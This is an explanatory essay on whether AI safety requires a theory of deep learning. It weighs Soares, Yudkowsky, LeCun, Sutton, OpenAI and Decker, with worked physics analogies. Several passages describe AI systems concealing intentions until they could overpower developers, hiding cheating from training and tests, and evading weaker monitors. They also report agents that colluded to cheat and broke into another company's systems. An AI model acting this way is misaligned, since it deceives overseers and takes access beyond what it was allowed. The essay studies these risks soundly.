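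Dietterich (2025) points out that existing mathematical learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, which roughly means the same kinds of input in the same proportions.

The premise is true, but it applies to all testing, including tests of wings, which also cover only the conditions tested. Training also seems to favour simple rules, so a network is unlikely to learn the one that returns 28. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because a shortcut may well be simpler than human values, which have many exceptions and fine distinctions.

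### Conditions nobody can rehearse

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares imagines a country that is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator. It first tests him as mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out, and commanding a real army would give him options he never had in the town. Similarly, developers can safely test an AI only while it has no real chance of overpowering them. They could make it seem to have that chance, but the AI might recognise the test.

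Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares develop this point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could do so if it preferred. They argue that developers have to do their alignment work Before, and that it must still hold After.

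The best reply comes from an alignment researcher in a discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who expects many Bobs. Companies already give AI systems short, well-defined jobs and will give them longer ones, so Bob would serve as an intern, a manager, the real mayor of a town and the governor of a province before anyone offered him control of the country. For trouble to appear only after he took that last job, every earlier Bob would have had to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at ordinary work. The researcher thinks people would be far more likely to see a series of increasingly large failures. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect a clean break between the AI that people can safely study and the AI that is too strong to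 stop.

Others in the discussion answer that the argument doesn't require a sudden change. Even if growth is gradual, at some point a system could win, and developers would be relying on methods they had refined on systems that could not. One participant adds that a falling rate of observed misbehaviour will look like progress even if the cause of the misbehaviour remains.

Gradual growth in AI capabilities helps a lot because it makes each extrapolation shorter, but people still have to make the last one. How much that matters depends on whether an AI with bad aims would wait to act until success was likely. Such systems would give people plenty of warning if they acted early and clumsily, but if they waited, a good record would be little evidence of safety. The researcher finds waiting implausible because a weak model would have to hold back for the benefit of a stronger one several generations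 later. Nobody can yet check this on systems strong enough to benefit from waiting.

### From the tested to the untested

Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, imagines people who learned to fly before they had calculus or any theory of how planets move. With enough money and stubbornness, they might reach space by trial and error, but they couldn't reach the Moon by pointing the rocket at it, because the rocket's path would curve. Soares would have them start with the easier question of how to fire a cannonball so that it orbits a perfectly round, airless Earth.

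Newton's mechanics gives the answer. A ball fired level falls 4.9 metres in the first second, however fast it is moving sideways. At 7.9 kilometres per second, the Earth's surface curves away by the same 4.9 metres over the distance the ball covers, so the ball never gets nearer to the ground. This speed is √(*gR*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres.

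Gunners with slower cannons would have seen almost no sign of this. On the airless Earth, a ball fired level at 500 metres per second from a 100-metre cliff lands about 2.3 kilometres away, where the ground has curved down by only 40 centimetres. A range table that treated the Earth as flat would be accurate enough for all their guns. Extended to 7.9 kilometres per second, the same table would give a range of 36 kilometres, but a ball fired at that speed would never land.

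Yudkowsky, whom Soares thanks for the idea, had already drafted it as a dialogue, which he published later. In it, an aircraft enthusiast insists that the pilot can steer on the way and that calculations about cannonballs have nothing to do with real spacecraft. The rocket theorist answers that nobody in their world knows any path that ends at the Moon, and that steering is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know roughly where to go. The calculations therefore aren't meant to make a nearly certain arrival completely certain.

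Real space programmes had Newton's theory and still needed many attempts. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959, and the first six American Ranger probes failed, more than 270 years after Newton published his laws. Soares doesn't claim that theory is enough, and he calls safety engineering indispensable. The comparison with rocketry can't show that AI developers will have only one attempt, since rocket engineers had several.

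The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, is a stronger precedent for the third premise. The team stacked uranium and graphite in layers and counted neutrons as the pile grew. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, the pile multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself. The inverse of the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as *k* approaches 1, so the physicists could use measurements taken at safe levels to predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They also knew that a small share of the neutrons would emerge seconds late, which would give them time to control the reaction. Nobody has a comparable quantity to plot for an AI system that is close to escaping control.

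The premise is easiest to defend as a claim that people need enough explanation to tell which differences matter in an extension like this. One participant in the *Non-review* discussion remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The exception is a machine that plugs into the wall, since American sockets supply 120 volts and Australian ones 230. People can foresee that problem without a complete theory of the machine, but they need to know that the voltage matters and the hemisphere doesn't.

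Quintin Pope, in *My objections to We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, objects to comparing AI with fields such as rocket science and considers raising children an important analogue to training a network. Parents raise children, and voters give politicians control of armies, without a theory of minds. But they have thousands of years of experience of how humans turn out, and there is no such record for AI.

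### No second attempt

Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to undo. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can speed up faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand attackers looking for a case the designers missed, and with advanced AI the attacker might be the system itself.

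Kraus thinks such comparisons are informative but prove little. A misaligned AI might also fail to defeat humanity. AI companies could make it harder to steal a model's weights, biology laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a stronger system writes. Each would give people a better chance of surviving a failure and learning from it, and none requires a theory of how the system thinks.

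Most failures allow a second attempt, as when a space agency loses a probe and builds another. The exception would be a failure that disables everyone who could correct it, and it is uncertain whether an AI could cause one. But the premise concerns only some failures, and even a small chance of losing everything is a good reason for caution. Kraus, despite his doubts about the book, agrees that a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

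Someone who accepts all four premises has a reason to delay building such systems, not just to fund more theorists. Soares drew that conclusion in 2023, when he mainly recommended stopping and offered making AI a science again as a fallback. MIRI spent most of its history trying to develop a mathematical foundation for alignment, according to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, but has since turned to outreach and policy because it expects powerful AI to arrive before the theory is ready.

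### A theory of what?

People who call for a theory of AI want different things.

| Theory of | What people could work out from it | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What a network will learn from given data | Belkin; Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues |
| One trained model | Why this network gives its answers, and what it would do elsewhere | Amodei; also Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues |
| Minds in general | How anything that reasons and pursues goals behaves, however people built it | Soares |

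Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) quotes the machine-learning theorist Misha Belkin, who calls a mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk." By theory he means finding precisely measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists and engineers do, rather than proving theorems. He is optimistic about such a theory because deep learning works on so many kinds of data, which suggests common principles.

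Some of what Belkin describes would be only empirical regularities, like Kepler's ellipses. But Belkin also wants to understand the principles, and that understanding usually starts with finding the right quantities to measure.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to explain how training data shapes the structures that form inside a network, and how those structures affect its behaviour in new conditions. They describe two skills, "reading" the structure of a trained network and "writing" by choosing data whose effects people understand. They propose starting with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.

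Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks for something narrower: a better view of a model's internal workings. He argues that people keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour, and that such a view would help to bound its possible errors. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to provide it by finding the mechanisms inside a trained network that produce its behaviour.

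Yudkowsky and Soares support that research but think it has barely begun. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they compare building AI to alchemy, and their chapter on companies' alignment plans is titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. The researcher Ali Rahimi made a similar charge against machine learning in 2017. The comparison is fair in one respect. Alchemists had plenty of know-how and could make acids and alloys, but they could not have worked out from what they knew that no furnace would ever turn lead into gold.

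In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast current models with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would alter its play. The best comparable feat the two had seen in a language model by the end of 2024 came from researchers at the laboratory Transluce, who studied a model that said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. They found that parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses were strongly active, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When they suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. He and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth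 of the way to where it needs to be.

Amodei's kind of theory could be enough to assure the safety of one fixed model in one kind of use. But a developer who wants to predict what the next model will be like needs a theory of training. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that changes as it grows more capable or designs its own successors. What people learned about the first system's internals might not apply to later ones, so they would need a theory general enough to cover minds that nobody had examined.

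### Did theory make steam boilers safe?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the steam engine as a precedent. Steam engines came from tinkering, but as engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents and the British and French governments investigated. A deeper theory, thermodynamics, then became necessary for safety. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes one of these accidents, an 1817 boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steamboat at Norwich. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron.

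None of those remedies came from thermodynamics. Sadi Carnot published its founding text in 1824, and others developed its modern form around 1850. Carnot wanted to know how much work an engine could get out of heat, and his theory does not predict when a boiler will burst.

Simple mechanics gives the stress in a boiler's plate. In a cylindrical boiler of radius *r*, steam at pressure *p* pushes the two lengthwise halves apart with a force of 2*rp* per metre of length. Two strips of plate, each of thickness *t*, hold the halves together, so the stress in the plate is *pr*/*t*. With a radius of 0.6 metres, plate 10 millimetres thick and a pressure of 4 atmospheres, the stress is about 24 million newtons per square metre. Sound wrought iron can bear more than ten times that. Doubling either the pressure or the radius doubles the stress. The formula can't detect rust, bad rivets or a jammed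 valve, so boilers also needed inspectors.

The French investigation relied on measurement. The government's rules required metal plugs that would melt before the steam got dangerously hot, so regulators had to know the temperature of steam at each pressure. François Arago and Pierre Dulong measured it up to 24 atmospheres. Their table was an empirical regularity, and it gave regulators the temperatures they needed.

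Explosions also continued after thermodynamics was mature. A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and American mechanical engineers did not publish a national boiler code for another decade. The precedent therefore supports a weaker claim than Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make. Engineers needed some theory to make boilers safe, but mostly the theory of stress in metal rather than thermodynamics, and they also needed measurements, tests, inspection and law. The paper's other example, nuclear power, supports its claim much better, because physicists understood the chain reaction before they built a reactor.

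Thermodynamics did more for performance. Under Carnot's theory, an engine can turn at most 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of its heat into work, where *T*₁ is the temperature of the steam and *T*₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 16 per cent for steam at 100°C and 31 per cent for steam at 180°C, which has a pressure of about 10 atmospheres. So the theory gave owners a reason to want higher pressures.

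### Understanding may raise capability first

Soares expects the same to happen with AI. He predicts that anyone who could see in detail how a large network works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences. Tidying the mess would make the system easier to direct, but also faster and more accurate. He guesses that capability would improve sooner, because it is easier to notice that a system is doing something stupid than that it has the wrong aim, and that alignment would then always be catching up. Soares had already conceded in 2016 that his own institute's mathematics might help with both capability and alignment, just as calculus helps people both build rockets and aim them.

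Hoogland's more practical reason to expect overlap is that alignment and capability techniques are often the same methods with different data. For example, rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems makes it better at reasoning, and rewarding it for answers that people prefer makes it a better-behaved assistant. Anyone who learned to predict the effects of such training could use that knowledge for either purpose.

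This seems plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and it is in some tension with another of Soares's views, that the fastest way to more powerful AI is to keep building larger networks, which teaches people little about how they work. If that is right, a lack of understanding has not limited AI's capabilities so far, and slightly more understanding might not speed up progress much. Both claims could be true if understanding became more valuable once building larger networks stopped helping.

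The objection also does not refute the four premises. It shows that theory has a drawback, and that its benefit depends on whether anything can stop companies from using each new insight to race ahead. Soares suggests that, in a world with a real science of AI, regulators could license a more capable system only when its developers fully understood the one they already had. Researchers could show that they understood a system by writing small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does, or by predicting strange failures before anyone observed them. Several teams with competing theories might then reach a consensus that officials could follow. He fears that officials will instead hear one company boast that its AI rarely uses bad words and another promise to have its AIs police each other, and that officials will be unable to tell a real solution from a fake one.

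That is a separate argument for theory, and a good one, because it would hold even if developers had many attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim in the supplement to their book, that people cannot tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. Kraus calls this rather bold, and it is hard to see how Yudkowsky and Soares could know it.

### A new theory can fail too

A theory of AI would also have to be used in conditions where nobody had tested it. Soares grants this and gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which worked for centuries but would ruin a mission that travelled near the speed of light. Newton's value for a spacecraft's momentum is off by less than one part in a billion at 11 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of a flight to the Moon, but it is about 13 per cent too low at half the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slow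 drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't fully explain.

Soares proposes that people with an early theory of AI use it only for the least demanding task that would make the world safer. Newton's mechanics, for example, is incomplete but good enough to put a satellite into orbit. But people would have to judge which tasks were undemanding, and they might not be able to work that out from the theory, just as nobody could work out from Newton's theory alone that it would break down near the speed of light.

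A theory can't give the guarantee that seems necessary when there is no second attempt. But it does give researchers grounds for predicting what happens beyond the last measurement, which a table of results alone does not. It also makes predictions about many things, so researchers can look for its errors in cheap, safe experiments before anyone relies on it for something important.

### Theories of systems that did not yet exist

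In 2016, MIRI was studying questions such as how to reason about mathematical claims too hard to check, and how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Its test problem was to program an immensely powerful computer to produce as much diamond as possible. Soares thought advanced AI might be decades away and unlike any existing software, and this was one reason he chose abstract questions that would apply to any design.

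Since then, companies have built very capable systems by training networks on text, without using this work. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* applies the charge of alchemy to the early alignment researchers instead, arguing that they had made basically no progress after years of effort. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book still relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. A commenter on Soares's 2023 essay says that before there were working systems to study, people accepted a theory of AI mainly because of the status of whoever proposed it.

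A theory can come long before the machine it describes. The theory of orbits was more than two centuries old when the first satellite was launched, and it applied because satellites obey the same laws as moons. But while Newton had moons and planets to observe, theorists of minds in general had only humans and other animals, and nobody knows whether any laws cover both these minds and trained networks.

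AI science may also be missing more than a single theory. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* imagines people in 1400 trying to reach the Moon. They lack the mathematics and physics, but also chemistry, materials science, precision engineering and even the habit of systematic research. They can't tell what to work on first, and the essay concludes that theoretical work, engineering and the study of existing networks are all reasonable bets.

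The objection is strongest against the programme that MIRI was pursuing in 2016. It has little force against Belkin or Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who study the networks that companies now train and can test their ideas on those networks.

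## Why do others say AI engineering can proceed without one?

Many AI researchers would welcome an explanatory theory but see no reason to wait for one. The best-known statement of this view came from a dispute in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

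### The alchemy dispute

Bownds (2018), in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, quotes the journalist Matthew Hutson's summary of the complaint that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others didn't, and had no rigorous way to choose between network designs. François Chollet, at Google, added that people relied on "folklore and magic spells".

*An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) described some of the symptoms. Engineers adjusted a network's design until the usual training procedure worked on it. A procedure that reduced the error on the training data faster could then leave the network worse at handling new data. In two reported cases, changing the order in which the computer added up its numbers could make training produce a very different result. In another example, a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program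 divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary software bug.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. LeCun agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods and tricks is also a goal and usually comes before understanding. He said Rahimi should work on the theory if he was unhappy with its state.

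In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi replied that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems so that people with a gift for building networks could pass on what they knew. Their work looked like magic to newcomers because they talked about whole models and never about small building blocks.

A problem with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates what a simple theorem can do. Suppose the error is ½(*u*² + 10,000*v*²), which is smallest when both weights are zero. With a learning rate of η, each training step multiplies *u* by 1 − η and *v* by 1 − 10,000η. If η is above 0.0002, *v* overshoots zero by more each time and grows without limit. If η is just below that, *v* converges, but *u* shrinks by only about 0.02 per cent a step and takes roughly 3,500 steps to halve. The calculation explains why training is slow and how to fix it. If an engineer rescales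 *v* so that the error curves equally in both directions, a single step with η = 1 brings both weights to zero. One of Rahimi and Recht's own examples, a two-layer network on which training never settled, had this general kind of uneven curvature.

The two sides agreed about most of this. Rahimi and Recht wanted better experiments more than new mathematical theories, and did not want to slow invention. Rahimi even called alchemical methods important, because they fix immediate problems. LeCun had spent years organising workshops to interest mathematicians in deep learning. They still disagreed about whether researchers should be embarrassed by methods they can't explain. Rahimi and Recht thought "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort, while LeCun thought it was reason enough to use a method.

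### Machines that came before their theories

LeCun supported his reply by listing inventions that preceded the relevant theory, including the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He said this happens because theorists like simple phenomena and won't take on a complicated one until it matters in practice. He compared criticising today's engineers for their lack of theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot.

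The list is weaker than it looks, because whether practice came before theory depends on which theory one picks. LeCun is right that radio preceded information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. But James Clerk Maxwell had predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The telescope fits LeCun's pattern better, though Johannes Kepler explained how it worked within about three years and used the explanation to propose an improved design. The Wright brothers, as described earlier, had some of the relevant theory but lacked much of it.

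Still, LeCun has a few clear cases of engineers building useful machines before anyone could explain them, and a few are enough to show that it can be done. Neural networks are now one of those cases. His reason for the pattern also implies that theorists should be turning to neural networks now that these systems are obviously important in practice.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

A second argument comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton concluded from seventy years of research that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power had outperformed methods built on human insight, usually by a wide margin.

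Chess is his first example. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat programs containing knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges and particular solid shapes, but later replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

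Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake because building in knowledge always helps at first. Computing power seems roughly fixed over the few years a research project lasts, but it grows over longer periods. If the cost of computation halves every two years, waiting seven years gains more than a trick that makes a program ten times as efficient, and after twenty years the same money buys about a thousand times as much computation.

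Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes much the same argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that greater computing power drives progress in machine intelligence, and he regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

Sutton objects to programming in what people know about chess or speech, though his lesson is often taken as an argument against theory in general. A theory of how training shapes networks would contain no facts about either subject, and it could help engineers design the general learning methods he favours. He also does not reject all built-in structure. Convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, is an idea about images that people supplied, and he notes that modern vision networks keep it.

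Sutton's essay does bear on explanation in one place, where he writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, there is probably no short account of what a trained network has learned. That would make it harder to inspect a model before trusting it, but it wouldn't make inspection unnecessary.

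### When theory pointed the wrong way

LeCun's most serious charge is that respect for theory led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. He says they had ample evidence that the networks worked, but gave them up because nobody could prove that training would find a good answer.

The missing proof concerned the shape of the error. For some simpler methods the error is *convex*, meaning that it forms a single bowl and going downhill always leads to the bottom. Networks have no such guarantee. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*, and be trained to return 1 when given 1. Its squared error is (*ab* − 1)². The error is 0 when both weights are 1 and when both are −1, but halfway between them, where both weights are 0, it is 1. A bowl can't rise between two of its lowest points, so this error isn't convex. The slope at the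 halfway point is also zero, so a network that started there would never learn anything.

But small enough steps from almost any other starting point lead to one of the perfect answers. Researchers were right that training could fail, but many took this as a reason to expect that it would. They moved to convex methods that came with proofs. LeCun compares them to someone who drops their keys somewhere else and looks for them under the street light. One of the methods he mocks is random features, the subject of Rahimi and Recht's prize-winning paper.

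His history leaves out other causes. Neural networks needed more data and faster computers than most researchers had before about 2010, and rival methods often did better on the problems people were working on at the time. But the episode shows that a correct theorem can mislead people when it answers a slightly different question from theirs. British mathematicians made a similar mistake about wings when they rejected circulation theory for failing their standards of rigour. Better use of theory corrected that mistake, and an explanation of why training so seldom gets stuck would have helped neural network research in the same way.

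Theoretical computer scientists also responded to the streetlight analogy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* agrees with LeCun that anyone with a practical goal should use whatever works. But it argues that someone who wants to understand an unfamiliar subject can sensibly start with the parts that are easiest to study and work outwards. It also compares machine learning to cryptography before Shannon and others gave cryptography a mathematical foundation.

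A missing guarantee should worry people more for some purposes than for others. A laboratory that tries an unproven training method and fails loses some time and money. If it relies on an unproven method to keep a powerful system under control, a failure may harm other people.

### Does safety come from iteration too?

LeCun's list of inventions, Sutton's lesson and the neglect of neural networks all concern building capable systems. The claim that safety can also do without theory needs a separate argument, which LeCun has made.

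LeCun made this argument most fully in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A jetliner with two engines can carry people halfway round the world, even though each engine is enormously complicated and runs very hot for many hours at a time. LeCun says engineers achieved this by fine-tuning the designs for decades, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He adds that engine makers have no separate group for safety, because a better turbojet is also a safer one. He expects AI developers to likewise add guardrails, see where they fail and correct them, and he calls it ridiculous to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone.

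LeCun describes iteration fairly, but the people doing it understood a great deal about heat, airflow and metal. When an engine failed, they could usually find out why, and from the explanation they could tell which other engines to worry about. LeCun is also too quick to equate performance with safety. An engine that stops in flight is both useless and dangerous, so improving its reliability solves both problems. But an AI system can do its job extremely well and still cause harm by the way it does it.

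LeCun's optimism does not extend to the AI systems that most people now use, so quoting him on turbojets to defend present-day chatbots leaves out part of his view. In the same interview, he agreed that large language models are not controllable. He expects safety to come from a different design, in which a system can act only to achieve a stated objective within built-in guardrails. He later told an audience at Brown University that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

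LeCun repeated the comparison in July 2025, in a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner was to blow up, though he admitted that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem". The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance does need official approval, but that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. His answer is reasonable for chatbots but much less convincing for agents that can write and run software by themselves.

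### What the laboratories say

OpenAI makes a more careful case for iteration in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes the company's method as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single moment, and thought people could prepare only by practising on weaker systems and treating them with exaggerated caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

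The same statement borrows from aerospace the idea of using several safeguards together, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If three safeguards each miss one failure in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, only one failure in a million gets past all three. If they tend to miss the same failures, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred. To judge which figure is closer, people need to know something about why the safeguards fail.

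OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of this cycle. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that iteration can work. It also counts against LeCun's claim that better systems are safer, since OpenAI traced the failures to the same persistence that made the model useful. The method depended on the first failures being mild enough for people to notice them and switch the model off.

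In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a writer at MIRI argues against the idea that only further building counts as science. The writer says that people can form theories from what they have already observed, and that nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that may well kill everyone. The writer adds that steady progress need not be slow. OpenAI itself expects AI to start changing the world within a few years, and to change it more than the last five centuries have.

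Iteration does depend on how quickly developers can fix failures compared with how quickly capabilities grow. Suppose developers need six months to discover a new kind of failure and fix it, while the systems double in capability, by some measure, every two months. When each fix is ready, the newest system is eight times as capable as the one that failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that precautions can stop working altogether between one model and the next. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts that speed matters, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that the work of preventing harm can keep up.

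In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki calls the study of AI systems largely an experimental science, in which the results of big training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them. He says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation (how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations) and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that the ability to check alignment methods by experiment is "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves".

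Pachocki is less relaxed about this than LeCun. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns. So he works without a theory because he has to, and treats the lack of one as a reason for caution.

### Patching the causes of crashes

In July 2026 the economics blogger Nicholas Decker's *AI Alignment is the Default* took the aviation comparison further than any laboratory has. It criticises *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI to research alignment, and only then continue. Decker says there is no grand theory of why aircraft crash. If metal fatigue in an engine brings one down, regulators require inspections for metal fatigue. Engineers also guard against crashes in advance by testing, building in backup parts and watching for anything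 unusual.

Decker adds that nobody is working out how to stop flying saucers from crashing, and that if someone invents them, engineers will make them safe by the same methods. He thinks the people who theorised about AI in the 2000s were in effect studying flying saucers, because they pictured a hand-written program and did not foresee machine learning. He also sees no deep difference between training a model to write working code and training it not to kill people, so he regards an aligned AI as simply a capable one.

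Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied by asking whether Decker's method would work on Decker himself. In his story, strong but very slow demons have enslaved Decker in Hell and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon behaves perfectly. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength. When he asks how they will prevent a revolt, they say that beatings have fixed every problem so far and that they will deal with new problems as they arise.

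Alexander argues that aircraft don't pursue goals or work around their tests. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to cheat, and in the attempt broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Alexander places AI systems somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and says nobody knows where.

He also doubts that correcting a model removes the cause of its bad behaviour. A child whose parents punish him for stealing biscuits may come to believe that theft is wrong, or may learn not to get caught. Similarly, if developers reward a model for success, sometimes on tasks it can't complete honestly, and penalise it whenever they catch it cheating, they may be teaching it to hide its cheating.

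Suppose Decker's method is applied to a system with 90 careless faults and 10 that it conceals whenever people are looking. Each round of testing finds and fixes nine in ten of the remaining careless faults and none of the concealed ones. After two rounds, about one careless fault remains, so the failures testers can see have fallen by 99 per cent, but all 10 concealed faults are still there. Inspectors who look for metal fatigue don't have this problem, because inspecting a crack doesn't make it harder to find.

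Decker could answer in several ways, and Alexander gives two of the answers in a footnote. Research seems to show that a model which learns to cheat in this kind of training doesn't immediately start misbehaving everywhere else. AI companies also seem determined to remove the impossible tasks that led to the July incident, and Decker recommends finding a cause and removing it in this way. Alexander accepts that this slightly weakens the incident as evidence. He worries more about training that pushes a model towards unintended goals even when the developers make no obvious blunder.

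Decker could also say that the demons had no way to see what their slave was thinking. He expects AI systems to monitor one another, and he compares this to a dictatorship that can read its citizens' desires. A commenter under Decker's essay objects that the monitors may be less capable than the systems they watch, and that nobody can yet read a model's aims with confidence. Current evidence favours the commenter. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable.

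His best evidence is probably the experience of alignment researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic values small experiments in which researchers deliberately produce a misaligned model, because they can then test remedies on it.

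Part of this optimism rests on a difference between models and aircraft. Garriga-Alonso thinks models understand human values fairly well because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That makes them more like people than like aeroplanes, and they could have learned human dishonesty from the same writing. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't yet really superhuman.

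Another commenter under Decker's essay suggests that he and his critics both extrapolate from present systems but disagree about what those systems are like. Decker thinks present systems are aligned and expects later ones to be much the same but cleverer. His critics think present systems already knowingly do things their users wouldn't want, and expect that to continue. More testing could settle part of this disagreement. But a model that has stopped cheating may produce the same test results as one that has learned to hide it, and researchers would need to know what the training had changed to tell them apart.

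## What can deep-learning theory already explain and predict?

Researchers can explain several features of how training proceeds, and developers can often forecast a large model's average error quite accurately before they train it. Nobody can yet predict which abilities the model will have or what aims it will pursue.

In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve other researchers published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the fullest case that more theory is on its way. They call the theory *learning mechanics* because, during training, the slope of the error moves a network's weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces move objects through physical space. They expect it to describe averages over many weights and examples, just as the theory of gases gives pressure and temperature without following each molecule.

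### Equations in full view

Developers choose or collect everything that determines a training run: the design of the network, the data, the measure of error, and the rule for setting and updating the weights. They can also record every weight at every step. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have to infer the rules by which a brain learns. The lack of a theory of deep learning may therefore be due to complexity rather than hidden causes, because billions of weights affect one another and the outcome depends in subtle ways on the settings.

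Having the equations is an advantage, though turbulence shows that it can be a smaller one than it sounds. Developers have the text they train on but no mathematical description of the process that produced it, which is people writing about the world. The paper acknowledges that nobody has found a simple description of such data.

### Five lines of evidence

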